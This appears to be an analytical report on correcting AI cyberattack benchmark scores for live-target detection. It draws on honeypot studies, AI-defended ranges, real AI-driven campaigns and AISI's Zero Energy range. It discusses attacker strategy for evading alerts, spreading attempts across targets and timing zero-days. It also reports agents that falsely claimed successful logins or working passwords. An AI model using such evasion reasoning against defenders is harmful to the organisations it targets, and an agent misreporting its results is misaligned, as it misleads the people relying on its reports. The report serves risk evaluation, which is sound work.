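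The block was also milder than a terminal failure usually is. It applied to one client and lasted 15 minutes, which is enough to end a 90-second session but would only delay a longer attack. In another test, five attacking agents worked together, and the service blocked three of them within a minute of giving them the bait. It refused their next 58 requests, while the other two agents kept their access. None of the five exported any records, but all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so the defence explains little of that result.

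In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had a valid key used the decoy key instead, and the service blocked it. An organisation that runs its own AI agents may therefore not want every use of a decoy to have severe consequences.

Decoys can also waste an attacker's money. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) put an agent on a network of 12 vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots. The agent used OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, and could spend $1 to $5 on model use. They compared three ways of dividing the money among the machines, running each three times at every budget.

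With a $5 budget, the agent broke into an average of 2.33 genuine machines when it picked targets at random, 3.00 when it split the money equally, and 3.66 when it favoured machines that seemed genuine, had serious flaws and hadn't already used up much of the budget. The maximum possible on this network was four. The best method spent only about $0.18 of its $5 on honeypots. With a $1 budget, all three methods averaged 0.33 machines.

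That is a small discount, but these honeypots never raised an alarm, and raising alarms is a large part of what real ones are for. If entering any honeypot ended the attack, an attacker that picked machines at random, and always succeeded on the four it could break into, would reach one of those four before any of the eight honeypots only one time in three. This is the ceiling p/(p + q) again, with the eight genuine machines it couldn't break into counted as harmless failures. The screening step in Xie and colleagues' agent rejected four of the honeypots and none of the genuine machines, which would raise the chance to one in two if nobody noticed the screening. The same eight decoys could therefore waste a few cents of an attacker's money or remove most of its chance of success, depending on what happens when it enters one.

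### The same attacker with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 against simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by AI agents. On two of the networks, each session lasted an hour and the researchers counted the flags the attacker captured. The figures below are for defenders that also used Opus 4.6.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
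|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same flaw. Defenders that covered every machine stopped the attack completely, but on the larger network they did so by making every server unreachable. A real company that did this would also shut out its own staff and customers. The researchers measured captured flags, not whether ordinary users could still connect, so an outage did not count against a defender.

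The tests also used two larger ranges from a company called CYBER RANGES, one modelled on an enterprise and the other on two organisations in a military exercise. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. In some sessions the defender ran on alias2-mini, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.6. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled by the end of each session, with times rounded to the hour.

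| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 6 in 5 hours, 11 in 4 hours | 6 in 12 hours | 11 in 5 hours |
| Military | 3 in 4 hours, 8 in 11 hours, 3 in 10 hours, 16 in 22 hours | 0 in 7 hours | 0 in 5 hours |

The paper reports that Opus 4.6, defending the enterprise range, cut the number of machines lost by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. That comparison uses the attacker's better result from two undefended sessions. The attacker controlled 11 machines in that session and 6 in the other, but crashed workstations held it back in the weaker session, so that isn't a perfect baseline. It also controlled 6 machines against one defender and 11 against the other. With so few sessions, we can't separate the defender's effect from ordinary variation.

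On the military range, the AI attackers compromised no machines in the defended sessions. The fairer undefended baseline is three to eight machines rather than 16, because the 16 took about 48 hours over several sessions and no undefended session of 11 hours or less reached more than eight. Not all of the drop is due to the defenders. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. That attack failed mainly because the range already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

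The number of alerts was a poor predictor of whether an attack would end. On the military range, the Opus 4.6 defender found 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for another six hours to get back in but failed. On the enterprise range, the same model detected 6,192 password guesses and blocked the attacker's address. The attacker still took over the system that manages the company's accounts, partly because the defender had left the default passwords on its own monitoring tools.

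In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 20 more contests on the same two ranges. Opus 4.6, again the attacker, imitated five known hacking groups and faced each of the two defender models once per group on each range. The researchers classified all ten enterprise contests as compromised and all ten military contests as defended or drawn.

The difference between the two ranges is not clear-cut. In one of the enterprise contests, the attacker controlled only two machines, which falls short of the paper's definition of a compromise (three machines or control of the account system). In one of the military contests, it took control of two machines after the defender's session had ended. Still, network layout mattered a great deal. The military range had strict barriers between its parts, whereas an attacker who got into the enterprise range could move around it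 easily.

Detection had little to do with who won. The defenders detected seven of the ten enterprise attackers, after between eight minutes and two hours, and all seven still ended up with at least two machines. The fastest detection came in the contest where the attacker took all 12 machines. On the military range, one attacker could retry with almost no consequences, and made more than 80,000 password guesses without the defender noticing. It still controlled nothing at the end, because there was no way in for those guesses to find.

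On the enterprise range, the attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to preparation, since alias2-mini often failed to replace default passwords. They conclude that changing those passwords beforehand mattered more than detecting the attacker in real time.

These 20 contests included no undefended sessions, so estimating how much the defences reduce attackers' performance requires the earlier baseline. Each combination of group, range and defender had only one run. The attackers also made little deliberate effort to hide, even when imitating groups known for stealth, so a more careful attacker might be detected later or not at all.

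Researchers at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and alias2-mini, led both studies. Their finding that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6 needs particular caution, since alias2-mini lost about twice as many machines on the enterprise range.

### Noise and disruption on working systems

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a live target, where, unlike in a simulation, testing can disturb real users. With permission from a large university, ten professionals and several AI agents searched for vulnerabilities in its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The best agent was a version of the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, that combined several 2025 models. It came second overall, and 9 of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were valid.

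The researchers note that a large scan can overload a service and that some exploits can change or delete data. So one of them watched each agent at all times and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. They saw no unsafe activity, such as outages, account lockouts or permanent data loss, from the agents or the professionals. This is some evidence that an agent can work on a live network for hours without breaking anything, although everyone had been told to avoid destructive actions.

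ARTEMIS placed second on a real network whose defenders had agreed to let it continue, so the result isn't evidence that the agents would have gone unnoticed. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Each approval prevented what might have been a terminal failure. A count of the approvals would have helped to estimate q, but the main results don't include one.

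ARTEMIS also had trouble telling whether an attack had worked. It reported logging in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Six of the 11 reports from another version, based on GPT-5, were valid. On a live target, mistaking a failure for a success can lead to further actions that defenders may notice. Lin and colleagues ran each version only once and say their samples are too small for reliable statistical tests.

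Ho's student pilot gave four models half an hour each on a simulated water-treatment plant and on a simulated business website. Claude Haiku disrupted the plant and found 8 of its 10 known flaws. The other three models kept the plant running but found only one or two flaws each.

The website results suggest that an agent can find many flaws without breaking anything. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 flaws there without causing any outage, while Claude Haiku found 7 and left the site failing about a third of its checks. Each model had only one run on each system, so the pilot shows that disruption varies between agents but not how often it happens.

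How much of an agent's activity triggers an alert also depends on the monitoring. AISI ran agents against a test version of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the real ones. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so q wasn't necessarily zero. But the result shows that an organisation can pay for an alerting product and still let attackers retry undetected if it relies on the wrong one.

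### Better at breaking in, no better at evasion

If models were getting better at avoiding detection, older experiments would overstate how much detection reduces newer models' success. The only direct comparison here comes from Irregular's set of 22 short tasks in three categories. The table gives average success rates for two successive OpenAI models.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
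| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion scores hardly changed, although the newer model did better in both other categories and more than doubled its average on Irregular's longer scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It had a 100% success rate in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks. Its 52% evasion average therefore includes two tasks it never solved, and more retries might not have helped with those.

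Irregular doesn't describe the evasion tasks or say how many runs each had, so the 52% success rate shouldn't be read as the chance that GPT-6 Astra escapes notice during a real attack. The tasks could also include work that an attacker can do on a copy, where a 52% success rate would matter little because the attacker could keep retrying.

A model can also become more dangerous on live targets without getting better at evasion, because an attacker who needs fewer attempts gives defenders fewer chances to respond. If each attempt has a 10% chance of ending the attack, raising the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 20% raises the maximum overall chance of success from 33% to 67%. The flat evasion score therefore supports continuing to discount offline results, but it doesn't justify keeping the discount the same size.

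### How large the discount is

The experiments don't support a standard discount. Some defences made no clear difference, while others reduced the attacker's success to zero. Most of the zeros came from defences that removed the way in, for example by closing a leak or cutting off the servers. These defences lower p equally whether or not anyone is watching, so a tester could measure their effect with an ordinary retry-based test on a properly secured system.

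The discount for detection and response is separate, and the evidence for it is much weaker. To isolate it, a tester would have to leave a working way in and switch on only the alarms and the response. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest. It kept the targets the same and strengthened only the defender's ability to detect attacks, and the agent succeeded less often with each increase. But even the weakest setting had a defender, so there is no undefended score to compare with. Each detection also took away only one of the agent's 8 to 12 rounds, which is much milder than losing access for good.

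The results differ most in how quickly defences react. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an automatic system refused the attacker's request within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy, even though the attacker had a valid key. The AI defenders on the two larger ranges often took half an hour or more just to notice an attack. An agent can make many attempts in half an hour, but few or none in a third of a second. A single value of q for a whole attack would hide the difference between an attempt that uses a planted key, where an automatic block could justify a q close to 1, and an ordinary failed login, where q may be close to zero.

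The attackers in these experiments are also weaker than the best current models. The strongest attacker to face a responding defender was Opus 4.6, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved AISI's undefended Zero Energy range in every run. Newer models may need fewer attempts, which would shrink the discount, but defenders can use them too. Until someone repeats the comparison with current models on both sides, an older agent's low success rate against an AI defender is weak evidence that a defended network is safe from a newer agent.

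## How the answer changes with the attacker and the number of targets

Even with good estimates of p and q, no single corrected score is right for every attacker. If a company notices a break-in attempt and shuts the attacker out, a spy who needs that company's files has failed, but a criminal who would settle for any company's files can try another company.

### Wide nets and single targets

Irregular uses this contrast to explain where its expected cost per success applies. Wide-net attackers are typically non-state groups with limited resources, and money is their main constraint. They go after many systems and don't need to succeed at each. They can often retry even against a single system, because a failed attempt may leave it unchanged. They face few consequences, because it's hard to prove who was behind an attack. Defenders have to pick out the real threats from many failed attempts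 and ordinary traffic.

Irregular's other attacker is a skilled group, often working for a state, that needs access to one particular live system. If it is detected, it can face legal or political trouble as well as the loss of access and exploits that any attacker risks. Irregular thinks a very high chance of success within a few attempts could matter more to this group than the price.

Money may limit attackers less than Irregular assumes, because those using stolen AI access pay close to nothing for another run. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found groups stealing login keys for AI services and using the stolen access to search for more keys.

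The two types also combine traits that can occur separately. The right correction to a score depends on how many different victims the attacker would accept and how much a failure at one of them hurts the attacker, and skill is a poor guide to either. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out by their orchestration (roughly, how well they organise the AI's work) and not by their technical skill.

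### One try at each of fifty targets

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company on a single live attempt. A criminal who uses it to make one attempt at each of 50 companies has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting into at least one. Fifty attempts at a single company would give the same chance, but only if failed attempts didn't hurt later ones. With 50 companies, the chance is 92% even if each one permanently blocks the attacker after a failed attempt, because the attacker tries each company only once.

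The attacker can also retry against each of many targets. In the right-hand column below, the attacker keeps trying each target until an attempt either succeeds or ends the attack on that target, with q at 10%.

| Targets the attacker would accept | One attempt at each | Retries at each until success or terminal failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 33% |
| 5 | 23% | 87% |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% |

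The middle row is probably the most surprising, because a spy who would accept any one of five ministries is much closer to the criminal than to a spy who needs a particular one.

Trying many targets also works better than retrying one when some targets are more vulnerable than others. Suppose the agent can always break into 5% of companies and never into the rest. Fifty tries at one randomly chosen company then succeed 5% of the time, while one try at each of 50 randomly chosen companies gets into at least one 92% of the time. So the best evidence about an attacker who tries many targets is pass@1 averaged over many varied targets. Pass@50 on one benchmark task might also be high, but it doesn't show that the agent would get into a second company.

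However, the chance of at least one victim can stay almost the same even when the number of victims falls sharply. If the attacker makes up to 50 attempts at each of 50 companies, the expected number of victims is about 46 when q is zero, 17 when it is 10%, and four or five when it is 50%. The chance of at least one victim is 99% or higher in all three cases. Alarms can therefore protect most of the companies even if they barely affect whether a criminal finds a victim.

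### When breadth doesn't help

An attacker who needs to break into one specific company gains nothing directly from attacking 49 others. The chance of getting into that company on one attempt is still 5%.

But a named victim can have more than one way in. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and state-backed groups have used ARTEX, an open-source system for running AI hacking agents, since at least August 2026. The FBI warns that these agents can map which organisations trust each other, break into a weaker supplier, and reach the main target from there. If a company had ten such suppliers and each attempt had our usual 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried each supplier once would have a 40% chance of getting into at least one. The attacker would still have to get from the supplier to the company.

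Having many targets also helps the attacker less if a failure at one target warns the others. If q is now the chance that an attempt leads to a warning that stops the whole campaign, the formula for a single target applies to all the targets together. With p at 5% and q at 10%, the attacker has at most a 33% chance of getting in anywhere, even with 5,000 companies to try.

A warning helps the next target only if it arrives before the attack, and recent public warnings have been much slower than that. According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours from initial targeting to privileged access. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out in early October, and the FBI's own alert followed on November 13, about three months after the first known misuse. Warnings also go out of date. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use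 Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists internet addresses that attackers had used, but cautions that some may since have passed to harmless services. Private warnings between organisations may be faster, but either kind is unlikely to stop an attacker who tries all 50 companies on the same afternoon.

Attempts at different companies can also fail together without any warning. If an attacker's only exploit has a 5% chance of working on the software version that all 50 companies run, trying it on all 50 still gives a 5% chance of breaking into at least one.

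### When to use a secret exploit

If one target discovers a zero-day exploit, the discovery can lead to a patch for all of them. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), modelled when the owner of such an exploit should use it. The owner can use it in any period, and the stakes vary between periods. The decision depends on two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that the exploit will still work next period if the owner uses it now, and persistence is the chance that it will still work if the owner waits. Persistence is below 100% because someone else may find and fix the flaw.

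Let s be the gain from using the exploit now, S its stealth, P its persistence, and V the value of still having a working exploit next period. If we leave out the model's discount on future gains, using the exploit now is worth s + S × V and keeping it is worth P × V. The owner should therefore use it when

s > (P − S) × V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the exploit, which is the extra chance of losing it multiplied by what it would have been worth.

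As an invented example, suppose that in nine months out of ten the available target is an ordinary one worth 1, and in one month out of ten it is a major one worth 10.

| Stealth | Persistence | Total value if used every month | Total value if saved for major targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The owner of an exploit should wait if the exploit would otherwise last and each use has an even chance of destroying it. There's little reason to wait if using the exploit is almost as safe as keeping it, or if it will probably stop working soon anyway.

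Attacking more targets and retrying on live ones both make an attacker easier to detect. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the software's maker to the flaw, an exploit has a 97% chance of staying secret after 30 attempts but only a 37% chance after 1,000. The owner of a valuable zero-day therefore has good reason to perfect it on a copy of the target and then use it sparingly. This owner would avoid the behaviour measured by a score based on up to a thousand live attempts.

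AI could weaken that reason in two ways. An attacker who can find another exploit for $20,000 loses little more than that sum and some time when a patch destroys the first one. AI also helps software makers find flaws, which lowers persistence. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on how fast this is happening. Big technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. If secret exploits don't last, then under the model their owners will use them sooner and on less important targets.

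### What happened in real campaigns

Four accounts from 2025 and 2026 let us compare the two types of attacker with real ones. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, that used Claude Code to break into organisations. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) covers a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who targeted a common brand of firewall and remote-access gateway. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's findings on many separate attacks since September 2026. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) describes a quieter Chinese operation that researchers at the software company ServiceNow saw.

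| Campaign | Targets | Known successes | What followed a failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | Not reported | Anthropic noticed the sustained activity on its own service |
| FortiGate devices | Number tried unknown | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | The attacker moved on to softer targets | AWS found the attacker's tools and plans on a publicly accessible server |
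| Attacks reported by the NCSC | Organisations in several sectors, no count | No count | The agents learned from it at once | Organisations reported incidents |
| Quiet Chinese operation | No count, but they included building management systems | No count | Not reported | ServiceNow's researchers observed it, by means they don't describe |

GTG-1002 shares traits with both of Irregular's types. It was a state-sponsored group seeking intelligence, and its targets included government agencies and major technology companies. But it attacked about 30 organisations, several of them at the same time. It got into "a handful" of them, or about one in six if that means five. Each organisation had a good chance of escaping, but the group still stole data.

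The group also didn't leave everything to the AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the move from scouting to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to spread through a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. The approvals came just before steps where a mistake could have serious consequences, as we'd expect from an attacker who cares about live failures, though Anthropic doesn't give the group's reasons. People also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

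GTG-1002 was stopped by its AI supplier, Anthropic, which detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and over the next ten days banned the accounts it identified. This kind of terminal failure affects every target at once. Successful attempts can also cause it, because they appear in the supplier's records too. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids it. The FBI finds that most attackers using ARTEX choose Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, partly because these don't visibly refuse requests that look like penetration testing.

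The FortiGate attacker is much closer to Irregular's wide-net type. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, they got into about 600 devices, an average of about 15 a day. They scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords, and AWS saw no use of software flaws on the devices. We don't know how many devices refused the passwords. Getting into 600 devices would be a 10% success rate if the attacker tried 6,000 and a 1% success rate if they tried 60,000. A wide-net campaign can therefore do a lot of damage with a success rate that would look negligible on a benchmark.

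This attacker did much worse after getting in. In their own notes, they recorded repeated failures against patched services and closed ports, and they couldn't fix an exploit that didn't work. Although they took over the central account systems of several organisations, they judged the most important machines in at least one confirmed victim's network too well protected. They could give up on those machines because so many other devices were available. An attacker who needed that particular victim could not have given up, and would have depended on the agent's success rate at the later steps.

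The NCSC says the new agent systems search exhaustively, cost little to run, and learn instantly from failures, so p may rise during an attack. It also says they are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future systems may be stealthier. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work. We can't estimate p or q from this evidence because it doesn't include a count of failed attacks.

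One victim, the European Commission, has publicly described its response. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs of an attack on October 22 and took several services offline as a precaution. The Commission also found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly. Detecting the attack may well have limited what the attackers got, but payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days.

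It also matters whether a reported number counts attempts or successes. In the FBI's November 13 alert, an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning separate customer accounts. In the version published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the same attack led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The first wording means the attackers could get into all of those accounts, but the second doesn't establish that they got into any.

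### Slowing down to stay unnoticed

The quiet Chinese operation is the closest of the four to Irregular's careful attacker. Michael Freeman of ServiceNow told TechTarget that its agents made only "a couple of probes every few days", too few to set off automatic defences. He said noisier attacks elsewhere kept the defenders busy, and he called the typical AI agent "a bull in a china shop". The staff who defend the network at Black Hat, a large security conference, agree that most agents set off every alarm and are easy to stop.

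An attacker who slows down makes fewer attempts per month but has a lower q. Suppose the agent makes two attempts every three days, each with a 5% chance of success. Fifty attempts then take about 75 days. If the slow pace brings q down from 10% to zero, the chance of success rises from 33% to 92%. A patient attacker can therefore get close to an ordinary pass@50 on a live target, but only when p is fairly high. At the same pace, an exploit that works once in 20,000 tries would take about 80 years on average.

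This evidence comes from one researcher at a company that sells security products, and Freeman himself accepts that such companies have an interest in overstating the threat. But it does show that an agent that is noisy in a test might be quieter if an attacker deliberately restrains it. A value of q measured on an agent running at full speed could be far too high for that attacker.

Careful attackers sometimes have more than one victim, too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies another espionage group that used AI agents against several high-value targets. Irregular's two types are better seen as the ends of a scale, and AI may be moving some spies towards the end with many targets by letting a small team handle many intrusions at once.

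### If nobody answers the alarm

All these corrections assume that a failed attempt on a live target can hurt the attacker. A sceptic could reply that many organisations miss or ignore their alerts, so an ordinary retry-based score is more accurate than a discounted one.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The FBI describes ARTEX traffic as noisy enough that it may set off alerts, but so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response before the attacker finishes. The basic alerting product in AISI's test flagged nothing, and Kevin Beaumont took ten days to notice that his honeypots were crashing. Outsiders, Anthropic and AWS, also exposed GTG-1002 and the FortiGate attacker. This last point is weaker than it looks, because each company could describe only what it had seen itself, and some victims may have noticed the attack and kept quiet.

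The objection is easiest to assess if we split q into its parts. Suppose half of all failures raise an alert, staff investigate one alert in ten, and half of their responses stop the attack. Then about 2.5% of failures end the attack. With p at 5%, the attacker's maximum chance of success is about 68%. It would be about 10% if every alert led to a response that stopped the attack. The agent makes the same amount of noise in both cases, so we can infer little about q from noise in a test unless we also know how often staff investigate alerts and how often their responses work.

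Speed has a similar effect. If a company needs a day to respond to an alert, an intrusion that takes three hours is over before q matters. For that company, the reasonable score is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can make before anyone responds.

The sceptic's argument is weaker when the target is well defended. At Black Hat, where skilled people watch the network throughout the event, the same noisy behaviour gets agents caught quickly. Suppose q is 1% at half of all organisations and 50% at the other half. An attacker with a p of 5% can eventually get into 83% of the first group and 9% of the second, or 46% overall. Putting the average q of 25.5% into the formula would give only 16%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. An attacker who targets many organisations benefits from the careless half without needing to know which organisations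 belong to it, while a spy whose one target is in the careful half still has a 9% chance of getting in.

Organisations that ignore alerts probably also leave old flaws unpatched and weak passwords unchanged, so an agent may not need many retries there. None of these accounts measures how often a failed live attempt leads to an effective response, so we can't say how many organisations are in each group. The score without a discount for detection may be about right for a small company with nobody watching its alerts at night, but it could be several times too high for a bank whose security staff can cut off an intruder within minutes.

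## How to audit a published score and report a better one

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Auditing these results shows where retries can remain in a perfect score, even though an attacker whose first run always works has no use for pass@k.

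### Twelve successes in twelve runs

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The models started without login details on an attacker's machine that could reach the network. AISI asked them to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the company's research division and gave no further guidance.

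GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Most headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker can't pick the fastest run in advance. Since every run succeeded, the expected cost per success is the average cost of a run, which could be somewhat above the median if a few runs were very long.

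Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, rather than human attackers with AI ones.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, the one-sided lower bound at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. The two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between both ends, starts at about 74%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the one-sided bound is 76%. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. AISI was right to leave that run out, since an attacker could start another, but counting it as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

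The runs were also more separate than a real attacker's would be. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to Constantin. Twelve runs of this length don't fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have used several copies of the range at once. Using separate copies is good practice for estimating a success rate, but an attacker who wants one company's files has only one network to attack, and traces of every earlier run remain on it.

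Repeated runs mattered much more on an earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview first completed it in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as small and weakly defended. Unlike Zero Energy, it also contained a planted way in.

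The two versions have estimated pass@5 scores of 92% and 100%, so a retry-based score would have hidden most of the improvement. Some of that improvement may be luck, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's estimated pass@1 and pass@5 are both 100%, so the choice between them doesn't matter there.

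### What the test conditions do to the score

AISI lists many ways Zero Energy differs from a real attack. Some make it easier and others make it harder, so an auditor should work out the effect of each one before deciding how far to trust the score.

| Condition | Likely effect on the score as a guide to a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Too high for someone using the public version, about right for an attacker who gets around the safeguards |
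| A router error gave the models access to internal systems | Too high for an attacker starting outside the network |
| AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation | Too high for networks that use the feature |
| The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Too high for fully updated networks |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
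| The models had no internet access and no human help | Probably too low |
| No security team watched or responded | Too high wherever somebody would have responded |

The router error deserves the most attention because it let the models skip part of the attack. They could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

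The 12 successes are therefore evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in. If a model could get past the outer machines only half the time, its chance of completing the whole attack would be about 50%, even if it always succeeded once inside. Real networks have configuration errors too, so the result is still some evidence about outside attackers, but it depends on an error that AISI didn't intend. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should resolve the question.

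The word "hardened" also needs checking. AISI calls its range hardened, but the range lacked some protections of a fully hardened network. GPT-6 Astra's success there therefore doesn't contradict its failure against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

How much these conditions matter depends on the claim. AISI says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. One criterion for that rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Zero Energy is strong evidence for most of this, although the router error weakens the "end-to-end" part. The criterion doesn't require the model to stay unnoticed, so the missing security team doesn't weaken this evidence. The same 12 runs are much weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-monitored company.

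### Retries hidden inside a run

A perfect pass@1 means the model didn't need repeated runs. It may still have made many attempts within each run, since a 15-hour run leaves time for them.

AISI's account of how the models worked suggests that they failed often. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Such research normally involves many failed experiments. The range had endpoint protection, software on each computer that automatically blocks or reports suspicious activity. But no person or AI system investigated its reports, so an agent whose tool was blocked could try a different one. In the corrected formula's terms, the range measured p against fairly good defences and kept q close to zero.

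Success, time, tokens and cost don't show how many attempts failed. Anyone who wants to apply the result to a monitored network should look in AISI's technical report for counts of failed attempts, alerts and crashes, preferably for each run. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of ending the attack, a run with 20 failures survives about 82% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 failures and 5% for 300.

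Without those counts, a reader can make a rough estimate from the length of the run. The table below gives the chance that the run finishes before defenders find and remove the attacker. It assumes that they are equally likely to do so in any hour, and that the attacker is exposed for the whole run.

| Average time defenders need | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra, median run (42.6 hours) |
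|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 52% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| 7 days | 97% | 91% | 78% |

Both models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but against defenders who need a day on average, the newer one would be about three times as likely to finish a median run, so speed distinguishes them better than the score does. Against defenders who need a week, the original score needs only a small correction.

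These figures may be too low for a well-prepared attacker, because some of the 15 hours of work could be done away from the live target. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't download the same commercial software and set up a local copy. A real attacker would probably run some of the models' experiments on such a copy first, and might then need only an hour or two on the real network.

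### When one run allows 999 answers

Some tests deliberately allow retries. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and three colleagues at AISI studied how scores change when models get more computing power during a test. In their main experiment, six models worked on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and other expert subjects. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers.

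The comparison used two versions of this set-up. In one, the model learned only that its answer had been saved, and had to judge for itself whether it was right. In the other, it learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. A run also ended if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

With feedback, a single run under these rules is a form of verified best-of-k, where k can be as high as 999. If each answer had an independent 1 in 200 chance of being right, a model that kept trying up to the limit would succeed in about 99% of runs. A tester could truthfully report this as a pass@1 of 99%, and a reader who didn't know the rules might think the model nearly always gets the answer right on its first try.

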